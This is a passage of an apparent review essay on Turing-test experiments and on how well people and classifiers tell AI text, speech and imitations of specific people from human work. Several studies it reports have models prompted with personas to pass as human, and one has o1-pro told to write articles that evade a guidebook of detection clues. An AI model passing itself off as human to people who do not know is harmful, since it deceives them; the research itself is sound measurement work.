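Time is probably not the main reason. The Canterbury judges took about 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine, almost exactly as long as Jones and Bergen's judges had in the replication, where GPT-5 and Llama still won more than half their games. Only four of the Canterbury games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, but the judges were wrong about the machine only once, so accuracy barely varied. Letting judges continue until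 they are ready may still help them, since a fixed limit forces undecided judges to guess.

The prompts differed a great deal. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student, make grammatical errors, answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and seldom ask questions back. Formal language with bad grammar is an odd combination for a student in a chat, and excessive formality was one reason judges in Rathi and colleagues' experiment suspected a machine. The prompt also told the model to delay its replies, but a language model can't control when its text appears on screen, so this instruction could have no effect unless the software added a pause, as Jones and Bergen's did.

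The prompt alone made a large difference in Rathi and colleagues' transcripts. Readers judged GPT-4o to be human 30% of the time when its prompt merely told it to persuade the judge, 64% when the prompt made it sarcastic and moody, and 84% when the prompt made it informal and prone to misspelling. Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of such personas. They compare the one in the earlier two-party test, where the prompt made GPT-4 young, sassy and "pretty bad at math", with Goostman's schoolboy. But a strict test of what a machine can do should give the machine a good disguise, and their own test did not.

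The choice of model probably contributed too. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 17% of its games against undergraduates when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a smaller three-party test by another researcher, with seven-minute games, in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten. Such high detection rates seem normal for models of that period without a well-chosen persona.

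The remaining difference between the studies is in the judges and their surroundings. Both used students, with an average age of 22 among those who played the machine game at Canterbury and 21 in San Diego, so age does not explain the results. But the Canterbury judges played a single game in a quiet room after a rehearsal, while Jones and Bergen's played several rounds online, where they may have been distracted. The San Diego undergraduates lost to ELIZA in 18% of games, while the Canterbury judges lost to GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable program, in only one of 37. A poor prompt alone is unlikely to have made GPT-4-Turbo that much easier to catch than ELIZA, so closer attention from the judges probably played a part.

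The prompt and the model seem to explain most of the disagreement, and the setting some of it, but no experiment has separated them. Doing so would require testing a model with Jones and Bergen's persona on judges in the Canterbury rooms. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental. That is doubtful, because two other models passed in about the same time in the 15-minute games.

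The disagreement about the pass mark matters less than it might. Jones and Bergen set it at 50%. In Temtsin and colleagues' man-and-woman game, judges were right 43% of the time, which does not differ significantly from chance. Jones and Bergen's judges correctly identified GPT-5 in 41% of the 15-minute games and Llama in 44%. If the 43% benchmark from Canterbury carried over to online participants elsewhere, these two models would have done about as well as the men in that game.

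### The same test by voice

All these judges read typed text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Volunteers recorded conversations with them about everyday topics, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. To make the systems more convincing, the researchers sometimes gave them a role, such as the speaker's mother asking about an exam grade, and they discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems can't yet imitate. By September 2025, 397 people had given 2,968 verdicts on the recordings.

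Even with this help, no system passed. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Listeners who were more familiar with AI did better, whereas knowledge of language models made no measurable difference in Jones and Bergen's text games.

Delivery, rather than the content of the replies, gave most systems away. Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities, and the systems came close to humans in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said a moment earlier. They did worst on qualities that text doesn't show. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, they rarely hesitated or said "um", and they had no audible breathing. Their emotional expression and manner were also less convincing. The researchers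 separately had speech software read out scripts, some of them lightly edited from real human conversations. Listeners found these more human than most of the nine systems but less human than actual people, so an artificial voice can make speech seem less human even when a person supplied the words.

GPT-4o was among the systems that failed to pass as human by voice, although with the right persona it had convinced 84% of readers in text. The two experiments are too different to compare exactly, but it would be strange to conclude that GPT-4o understands its subject only when the conversation is in text.

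### What a pass measures

Jones and Bergen argue that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. A machine can therefore be judged human more often than real people are, and results may change as people get used to new models, even if the models stay the same. Jones and Bergen do not present their result as proof of understanding.

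They argue that the machines can't have won through tricks alone, because a machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. Superficial flaws might make it fail, they say, but superficial tricks aren't enough for it to succeed. That requirement doesn't rule out winning by tricks, though. If a judge decides on the basis of slang and typing errors, a machine that is better at them than the other witness will win, however many real people it has to beat. Judges cited style more often than any other kind of reason.

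Passing is still decent evidence that a model can handle casual conversation, and even that it has a practical grasp of how a certain kind of young person chats. GPT-4.5 had to follow a conversation with a stranger who could bring up anything, and reply in character every time. ELIZA, which can't do this, lost most of its games.

Passing as human in conversation is very weak evidence that a model understands any other subject. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona added nothing to what it had learned about chemistry or law, yet it raised the model's win rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o can answer questions on thousands of subjects about which ELIZA has no information, yet the two did about equally well. A measure of understanding should depend more on what a model has learned than on the persona it is given.

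Different judges might learn more from the same format. The judges in these games were lay people who had no reason to ask about a subject they knew well, and in most games nobody tested the witness's knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts, and letting them practise with feedback. Experts in AI might get better at identifying the machine, but a judge would have to know some law or chemistry, and ask about it, to find out whether the machine understands that subject.

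## Are the signs of a machine gone, or do judges miss them?

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person for two reasons. The machine's text may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human text, so no judge could do better than guess. Or the text may still differ from human text, but the judge overlooks or misreads the difference. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over real people more often than chance, so most of them misread its text. A win rate near 50%, such as Llama's 56%, fits either explanation.

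Judges may fail to identify a machine because its text contains no signs of one, or because they miss the signs. If they miss them, another judge might do better, and so might the same judge a year later. Showing that signs exist is easier than showing that they are gone, because a single method that reliably tells the sources apart proves they exist, while a judge who fails may have looked for the wrong thing.

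### Two generations of answers

*Beyond pass or fail* measured the text and the judges separately. It used Strange Stories, a psychological test of short scenes that involve lies, irony or misunderstandings. Each scene ends with a question about what a character is thinking or doing. People and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5, answered questions about the same eight stories. The researchers paired each AI answer with a human answer about the same story and showed the pairs to 3,824 people, who gave one verdict each. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. About half saw answers by GPT-4, and the rest saw GPT-5's.

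The researchers used only answers that had earned full marks. This excluded one of GPT-4's 120 answers and none of GPT-5's, whereas only 295 of the 400 human answers in the GPT-4 series qualified. Judges therefore couldn't spot either source by its mistakes about the story and had to rely on how the answers were written.

To find out whether the writing still showed its source, the researchers measured 12 features of each answer, including its length, punctuation, typos and needless repetition. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up the weighted differences between the two answers' features. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-4 wrote longer and more repetitive answers than people did, with fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's, but they had more punctuation and few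 typos.

So the signs became fainter but did not disappear. The 12 features may not capture every sign, and a better classifier might find more. But nobody had asked either model to pass as human, so these figures don't show how much would remain if a model had a good persona prompt.

The researchers scored the judges by their sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which corrects for any tendency to favour the first or second answer. Suppose the task is to find the AI's answer. H is how often judges choose the first answer when the AI wrote it, and F is how often they choose the first answer when the AI wrote the second. Then

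d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Judges who choose the first answer equally often in both cases score 0, however strongly they favour it. If they favour neither position, H is simply the percentage of correct verdicts, and z(H) is half of d′. A d′ of 1.36 therefore gives a z(H) of 0.68, which corresponds to 75% correct. A d′ of 0.77 corresponds to 65%.

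| Judge and task | d′ for GPT-4's answers | d′ for GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, find the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model, find the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model, find the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People did much worse with the newer model, correctly picking the human's answer only about 55% of the time. GPT-5 did far better with the same pairs. Its d′ scores of about 2 convert to roughly 85% correct. Its true accuracy was probably nearer 90%, because the researchers calculated d′ for each pair from only eight verdicts, and their correction for perfect scores then limits it to about 2.6.

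The people who judged GPT-5's answers therefore had plenty of signs to notice. According to the researchers, one problem was that the judges still gave a lot of weight to length. Treating the longer answer as the machine's had worked well for GPT-4 but no longer helped much. The judges made little use of punctuation and typos, which had become better clues.

The judges' misses are partly excusable because the classifier learned its weights from pairs with known sources, while each judge saw a single pair and got no feedback. The researchers also collected new human answers for the GPT-5 series, so some of the decline may come from differences in those answers as well as in the model.

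GPT-4's score of −1.11 means it was usually wrong when asked to find the human's answer. It tended to pick the longer answer whether it was looking for the human or the AI, which helped it find the AI but made it worse at finding the human.

People were also clearly better when asked to find GPT-5's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though each pair contains one of each, so finding one identifies the other. Perhaps the question about the AI makes people look for habits they associate with chatbots, while the question about the human makes them look for something warmer and vaguer. Judges in three-party Turing tests usually have to say which witness is human. They might do better if asked which one is the machine, but that would need testing in a live conversation.

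All the judges also explained their verdicts, and people's explanations were a closer match than GPT-5's to the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5's explanations often named the right features but got their direction wrong. For instance, they listed more detail as a sign of an AI, although GPT-5 was more likely to choose "human" when there was more detail. Someone learning from GPT-5's explanations would therefore pick up some bad rules along with the good ones.

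### When colloquial Finnish misleads

In the Finnish test, the machine did try to pass as human. *Cultural Competence in Context* ran 36 three-party games with ChatGPT 5.2 over two weeks in May 2026. The researchers expected it to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

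Each participant judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. The judge typed a question, saw both answers side by side, chose the one they thought was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

The researchers got the persona by asking ChatGPT 5.2 for a prompt that would help a language model pass as human, then used what it suggested. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished and sometimes forgets details. Bergen had found that earlier models were not very good at working out for themselves how to seem human, but ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have managed it. The researchers added one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human witness's. This removed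 length as a clue, and length had been the main giveaway in GPT-4's answers to the Strange Stories.

They scored the judges with the identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, meaning they had the lowest confidence rating. Subtracting the incorrect verdicts from the correct ones and dividing by the total gives a ratio of 1/36, or 0.03. A ratio of 1 would mean that every verdict was correct, and guessing would give 0. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance, and it passed.

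That standard is easy to meet in a small study. With 36 games, the result is compatible with a true ratio from about −0.30 to 0.36, so Finnish judges may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The reasons they gave are more informative than the ratio because they show what the judges looked for in 178 separate exchanges.

One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their 10-year-old selves. The first witness said not to worry so much about what others think, and that things don't always work out straight away. This answer included "mee", a colloquial form of the Finnish verb for "go". The second witness recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin immediately after turning 18. The judge decided that the first was human because a comma was missing and "mee" was spoken language. The researchers use this exchange to illustrate how judges went wrong.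 The judge paid no attention to the advice, although the second answer was more specific and rather funnier.

Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. If colloquial language were unrelated to the source, they should have been right in about half of the 17 exchanges they decided. In these exchanges it was a good sign of the machine, and treating it as one would have given the right answer in 15 of the 17.

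This is probably because the model's prompt included instructions to use everyday expressions and not to write too formally, while nobody had told the human witnesses to be casual. The people who registered for the study were 37 on average, and some may have written fairly standard Finnish because they were taking part in university research.

In imitation games between people, judges have done best when they looked at language. Outsiders usually can't write the way locals do, and small slips give them away. The Finnish judges applied the same rule to a machine that could write colloquially on request. They recognised colloquial Finnish correctly but were mistaken in thinking a model couldn't write it.

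The ratio was −0.35 across exchanges where judges relied on any feature of the language. It was 0.14 when they relied on memories, tastes or other signs of a personal life, and 0.29 when they tested for known habits or limits of language models. There were only 24 exchanges of that last kind, and its advantage over other approaches could be chance. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the exchanges, so these figures are rough. Half the judges began by looking at language. Judges who looked for signs of a personal life at some point were less confident in their final verdicts, even though this was one of the more successful approaches.

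### Does it help to know AI?

Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish test, 55 used language models at least once a month and 31 at least once a week. But ordinary use mostly shows people how a chatbot writes as an assistant. Someone who asks for recipes or spreadsheet help gets polite, well-punctuated answers, and could easily conclude that a model can't write any other way.

Studies comparing more and less experienced judges have mixed results. Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models had no measurable effect in their text games. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were no better than others at judging GPT-4's answers. They were better at finding GPT-5's answers and made better use of punctuation and typos, but this advantage disappeared when the task was to find the human's answer. The researchers think that contact with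 chatbots helps people update their rules. This is plausible, though it is odd that the benefit depends on the wording of the task.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a very large effect. Nine freelancers, all native English speakers, read articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI and explained why in a paragraph. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

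Four of the nine judges either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human articles as AI, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for work such as editing and copywriting. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones.

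These five then read four more sets of articles, some written by other models and some disguised. Russell and colleagues found that the majority verdict of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought that people write more grammatically than machines. The experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines do, and knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". One of them had also noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in almost two thirds of GPT-4o's articles.

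For the hardest set, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they used and turned the lists into a guidebook. They gave this to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and told it to write articles that would get past a reader following the guidebook. The readers' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that set. Binoculars, a freely available detection program, caught only 7% of the AI articles, so the signs would have seemed to be gone to anyone relying on it alone.

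One of the five, however, identified between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, the same mistake the Finnish judges made. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of typical AI words, did worse on articles by Claude and wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in that set. These failures did not show in the majority verdict because the five looked for different things.

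Experience may have helped so much here, and not in the other studies, partly because the judges had a different kind of experience. People who edit a model's drafts for a living see its habits repeatedly and have to remove them, whereas people who ask a chatbot questions have little reason to notice its style. Russell and colleagues recruited people who used models this way, but the other studies mostly asked how often people used chatbots or how much they knew about them.

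The readers also had more evidence. An article contains far more text than one answer about a short story or a few chat messages, and someone who reads 60 articles can notice that the name Emily keeps appearing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inexperienced readers saw the same 60 articles and didn't benefit. Except in the last set, the models also had no instructions to hide the typical signs of AI writing, while Jones and Bergen's best witnesses had a persona designed to fool people.

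Five people are too few to show what frequent users in general can do. Russell and colleagues first found one excellent reader and then looked for four more with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well on the same articles. That is better evidence than the five highest scores from a large group would be. But editors and copywriters may also read more carefully than other people, so their skill might not come only from using AI. The articles also came from models released in 2024. The readers coped with o1-pro, which came out during the study, although they were less confident about it. We don't know how well they would do with the models of late 2026.

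These readers showed skill only at telling who had written the text. The researchers chose subjects that need no specialist knowledge, and factual accuracy was not an important clue for the readers. Someone who recognises AI writing by its vocabulary may not know whether the text is true.

### Judges who don't know that they are judging

All the judges so far knew that a machine had written some of the text. People usually get no warning when they read a product review or chat with a stranger. Kober and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in text conversations with an AI or a human experimenter. Ramos (2026) reports in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* that participants identified their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% if they did not.

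Only 21 people took part, all women, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but its direction is plausible. Epstein overlooked the signs in "Ivana's" letters for months because he had no reason to ask what sort of writer would produce them.

A Turing test probably underestimates how often a machine would fool people in ordinary life, because even a judge with poor ideas about AI knows to look for a machine. A machine that judges identify in most tests could still go unnoticed in a long correspondence with someone who doesn't suspect it.

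### Turing's jury

In his 1952 radio discussion, Turing wanted a jury of people who were not experts about machines. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury is "taken in by the pretence", according to the editors' summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

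Under these rules, a machine could pass if enough ordinary people missed or misread the signs in its text, even if a classifier or five copywriters could identify that text nearly every time. Passing also depends on when the test is run and who judges it, because people may learn that models can write slang, or may fall behind as models improve, as they seem to have done between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

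Turing's rule that judges should not be experts about machines is harder to apply now than it was in 1952, when few people had any experience of computers. Temtsin and colleagues followed it by excluding anyone from the computer science and philosophy departments, or with a similar background, from their human-and-machine games. GPT-4-Turbo still fooled only one of the 37 remaining judges. But the exclusion would not have affected an editor who corrects ChatGPT's drafts every day. She may know nothing about how a neural network works, and so might not count as an expert in Turing's sense, but Russell and colleagues' results suggest she would be one of the hardest judges to fool. Whether a machine passes could therefore depend on how many people like her are on the jury, which experimenters rarely report.

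There is still a good reason to exclude such experts if the game is meant to teach us something about thinking. They can identify a machine by its commas or the names it uses most, regardless of what it understands. GPT-5 explained the character's behaviour correctly in all its answers about the Strange Stories, but a classifier that measured things like punctuation and typos could still tell 93% of those answers from the human ones.

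## Do judges who know the subject catch what others miss?

Someone who knows a subject can look past punctuation and favourite names and judge whether a text is what a competent person would have written about it. A scholar who has studied one philosopher for twenty years ought to notice when an answer attributed to that philosopher contradicts his books. In 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, researchers tested this with a living philosopher and a language model trained to imitate him.

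### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The researchers trained it further on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote widely on consciousness, free will and religion. They then asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a self is and whether animals can suffer, and had the model answer each one four times. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett's view in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for quality. The model was also not copying Dennett. The researchers searched its answers for strings of six or more words that appeared in his works and found little beyond titles and stock phrases.

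For each question, judges saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and picked the one they thought was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Most of the 25 experts on Dennett's work had read more than a thousand pages of it. Another 302 judges were readers of a philosophy blog, more than half of whom had graduate degrees in philosophy. The 98 lay judges were paid online participants with university degrees, most of whom had never heard of Dennett. They each answered five questions and had to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher" without being told his name.

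| Judges | Correct choices among five answers | Rough equivalent in a choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | 24% | 55% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 75% |
| Dennett experts | 51% | 77% |

The last column makes these results easier to compare with studies in which judges see only two texts. Its figures are based on the same bell-curve reasoning as d′, and on the assumption that the model's answers vary in how convincing they are about as much as Dennett's do.

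The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, though Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted at least 80%. That is better than it sounds, because the model had four attempts at each question and one good one was enough to draw a judge away from Dennett. The lay judges' 24% does not differ significantly from guessing. Knowledge clearly helped, although different instructions may explain part of the gap between the two groups. But the experts did hardly better than the blog readers, so it seems that training in philosophy and some acquaintance with Dennett already gave a judge most of the benefit. With only 25 experts, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage over the blog readers.

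### One answer, two standards

When asked about consciousness, the model once replied that it is "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe" and that people leave it unexamined because it is so close to them that it intimidates them. This conflicts with the view Dennett defended for much of his career, that consciousness is the result of many ordinary processes in the brain and not a special force. The reply still sounds like philosophy because it makes a large claim and gives a reason for it.

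The judges also rated every answer from 1 to 5. The experts rated how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say, and gave this one 1.20, which tied for the lowest rating. The lay judges rated how much each answer resembled something a real philosopher might say. They gave this one 3.59 and Dennett's own answers an average of 3.11.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues agree with both groups. The answer is nothing like Dennett, but a philosopher with different views might well say something similar. The lay judges could assess only whether a philosopher might say it, and the text met that standard. This becomes a problem when a reader needs to know whether Dennett himself would say it but can't tell, as when a student asks such a model what Dennett thought about consciousness. The researchers warn of this and advise caution about releasing models trained on a single author.

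Some of what the experts knew had little to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the work of the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where 80% and 76% of them found the right answer. On the other eight questions, they were right 44% of the time. Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames, and some judges said afterwards that they had noticed this. A judge could use this clue without knowing either man's arguments, if they knew or guessed that both were on friendly terms with Dennett.

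Their knowledge also misled them. One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have none because they cannot act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose an answer by the model, which was that some robots already have beliefs. In his early work Dennett had argued that we may credit a chess computer with beliefs if doing so helps us predict its moves, so the experts had good reason to expect him to credit robots with beliefs too. Dennett later told the researchers that he still held this view of chess computers and wished he had said so in his answer.

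Lay judges, who had no such expectations, chose Dennett's answer to this question 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the experts. The numbers are small, and the difference may be chance. But it could also arise because people don't always say what a careful reader of their published views would expect, and a model trained on those views may stay closer to them than the author does.

### Professionals reading in their own field

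The Dennett experts knew the author whose work they had to recognise, whereas professionals who read applications and manuscripts usually know only the field. Ramos collected 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated material from human work. Seven of them concerned application statements or academic texts, and judges in those seven were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This slightly understates the professionals' accuracy, because a third of the judges were trainee teachers who did no better than chance. Without them, the average would be about 62%.

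Results varied widely around the averages. The table gives some results for judges with relevant training, from those seven studies and others in the review.

| Material | Judges | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by applicants to a physical-therapy course | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% |
| Reports on spinal scans | 5 doctors, from radiologists to a GP | 78% |
| Excerpts like those in German theses | 63 university lecturers | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
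| Statements by applicants to medical school | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Manuscripts on oral and facial surgery | 20 surgeons in that field | 54% |
| Translations from English into Arabic | 20 university language instructors | 28% of machine translations |

The two physical-therapy raters were clearly good at spotting the machine's statements, but two people can't represent their profession. The medical-school readers did much the same job with the same kind of text and were barely better than chance, so experience reading applications can't be enough. Perhaps the two raters happened to know how chatbots write, or the machine's statements in their study were clumsier.

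Expertise may not help an admissions reader much either. A personal statement is about the applicant's own life, and only the applicant is an expert on that. A reader who knows medicine can tell whether an account of a hospital ward is plausible, but not whether the applicant has ever been in one.

The surgeons' results are harder to explain. They knew the specialty and read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words. The copywriters who almost always identified AI articles had less text and no special knowledge of its subject, but they had long experience with ChatGPT's prose. The studies used different texts and models, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Still, if a model writes a competent paper in the standard form, a surgeon can't tell who wrote it by checking the surgery for errors.

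Many judges also seem to have used quality as a guide. According to Ramos, readers in several of these studies took the machine's documents for human work and also thought them better written. The language instructors, who compared machine translations with students' work, identified only 28% of the machine translations. They may have called most translations human regardless of what they read, or they may have recognised the better ones and credited them to people. If judges are mistaken about whether people or machines do better work, being trained to recognise quality would make their verdicts more consistent but more often wrong.

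The specialists found the machine's radiology reports easier to recognise than the other doctors did. The study included five doctors in all, so this is only a hint that subject knowledge helps.

### Readers of poetry

Poetry offers a clearer comparison, because researchers have shown poems to people who rarely read any and to people who write them. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot, and five were the first that ChatGPT produced when told to write in that poet's style. Readers sorted the two kinds correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly but significantly below the rate expected from guessing. They were more likely to call a poem human when ChatGPT had written it.

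In a second experiment, other readers rated ten of the poems and preferred ChatGPT's on nearly every quality, rhythm most of all. Porter and Machery think this preference explains the wrong guesses. ChatGPT's poems state a mood or a theme plainly, while the poets' are often difficult. Readers who expected a machine to write badly assumed that a poem they enjoyed was human and that a difficult one was a machine's nonsense.

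*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) argues that the title of their paper claims too much. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, went through all 100 poems and found that ChatGPT had written almost everything in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Its imitations of Walt Whitman rhyme neatly, although Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse. Davis proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet or a single couplet, or if it has four-line stanzas rhymed in pairs or alternately. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the poems in each group. Davis devised it after seeing the answers, which inflates its accuracy on these poems, but it also correctly classified as human-written 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of English verse.

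To apply this rule, a reader would need to know how stanzas and rhyme schemes work, and also that ChatGPT, around 2023, could hardly write poems without them. Knowing poetry alone may not be enough. Porter and Machery found that readers with more experience of poetry did no better, but nine in ten of their readers read poetry a few times a year at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts. Expertise could even have led to a mistake on one of the poems. When asked for something in the style of Chaucer, ChatGPT reproduced lines from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone who recognised them would have had good reason to answer that a human wrote them, and this would have been marked wrong.

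In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Keith Holyoak (2026), a psychologist who also publishes poetry, asked only two experts. He had spent three and a half months writing "The Sifter", an 18-line poem inspired by a line from the television series *The Leopard*. In that line, a dying prince searches the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak gave GPT-5 the same line and received 18 lines of rhyming couplets in under half a minute. He then showed both poems, without names, to a senior poet and critic and to a young prizewinner, and asked which was the machine's.

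Both were right. With only one pair of poems, two people tossing coins would both be right a quarter of the time, so the verdicts prove little and the poets' reasons are better evidence. The younger poet found the machine's poem bland and its form old-fashioned. The senior one called it a "closed system of platitudes" with a single inner voice, and pointed out that the speaker of the human poem turns to himself, to another person and then to a third. Both noticed that the human poem mixed different kinds of stanza. They treated complexity as a sign of a human author, the reverse of what Porter and Machery's readers did.

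Holyoak points out that experts and lay readers both tend to credit people with the poems they like, but they like different poems. The experts happened to prefer the human-written ones, so this tendency led them to the right answer. Even so, the senior poet remarked that a human could easily have written the machine's version, since there are plenty of bad poets.

### When the experts prefer the machine

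If experts recognise a machine by its poor writing, they should lose this advantage when it writes well. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) created roughly these conditions in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave three language models the same task. The 28 writers and 131 lay judges then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred and why.

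When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the machine's passage in 62%. The lay judges preferred the machine's writing in both conditions.

Lay judges mostly explained their choices by how well a passage flowed and how easy it was to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what an image or the shape of a sentence contributed, so they could see faults in the prompted passages that lay judges missed. They presumably looked for the same faults in the later passages and found fewer than in their colleagues' work.

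This experiment measured the writers' preferences without asking them who had written each passage, so the 62% doesn't show how often they were fooled. But if experts tend to attribute good writing to people, as Holyoak believes, the writers would have misidentified many of these passages too. In interviews after they learned who had written the passages, many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing. Their knowledge of the subject had let them recognise weak writing, which helped them identify the machine's work only while that work was weak.

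### Judges who know the person

A judge can also know the person being imitated. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations of the volunteer with a small language model. The volunteer and the imitations answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

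The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers instead significantly preferred the replies of a version that could look up the volunteer's old messages but had no training on how the volunteer wrote. The friends found that kind of imitation among the least convincing. It could find the right opinions, but it did not phrase them as the volunteer would. As with the "unmeasured forces", the text was less convincing to people who knew its supposed author than to people who had only a general idea of what such a person might say.

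Twelve judges and one volunteer make a very small sample, and the judges could only rank finished replies. *Who are you?* introduced the Personal Imitation Game, which tests friends in live conversation. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two witnesses, a person the judge knows and an impostor who imitates that person. When groups of three friends played it among themselves, the judge picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Being close friends seemed to make people better judges but also better impostors. Judges in the closest group were wrong every time, and those in the two next closest groups were always right.

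The researchers then built an AI version of one of themselves. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his life story, the results of a personality test and access to ten years of his messages. The judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers didn't tell them that an AI was playing, but 6 of the 20 said at the end, when asked, that they had suspected one. When the AI competed against one of his friends to pass as him, judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds.

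Neither result differs significantly from chance. The second is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been guessing or may have been quite good. The rules also made the task harder. Each round had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and players could not ask personal questions that would settle the matter at once, such as "What did I give you for your birthday?" The Loebner committee had also forbidden the questions that would have exposed its programs. The real man had to keep up two conversations at the same time, which probably made him seem less like himself.

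The judges' comments afterwards show that friends can notice details a stranger would have missed. The AI overused the favourite emojis of the man it was imitating, and it wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when he tends to save it for the end. One judge called the AI incompetent and got no reaction, but knew that the real man would have pushed back. Another identified him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The AI had the same chance to mention the city in its own conversation but didn't.

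### The woman who knew too much Shakespeare

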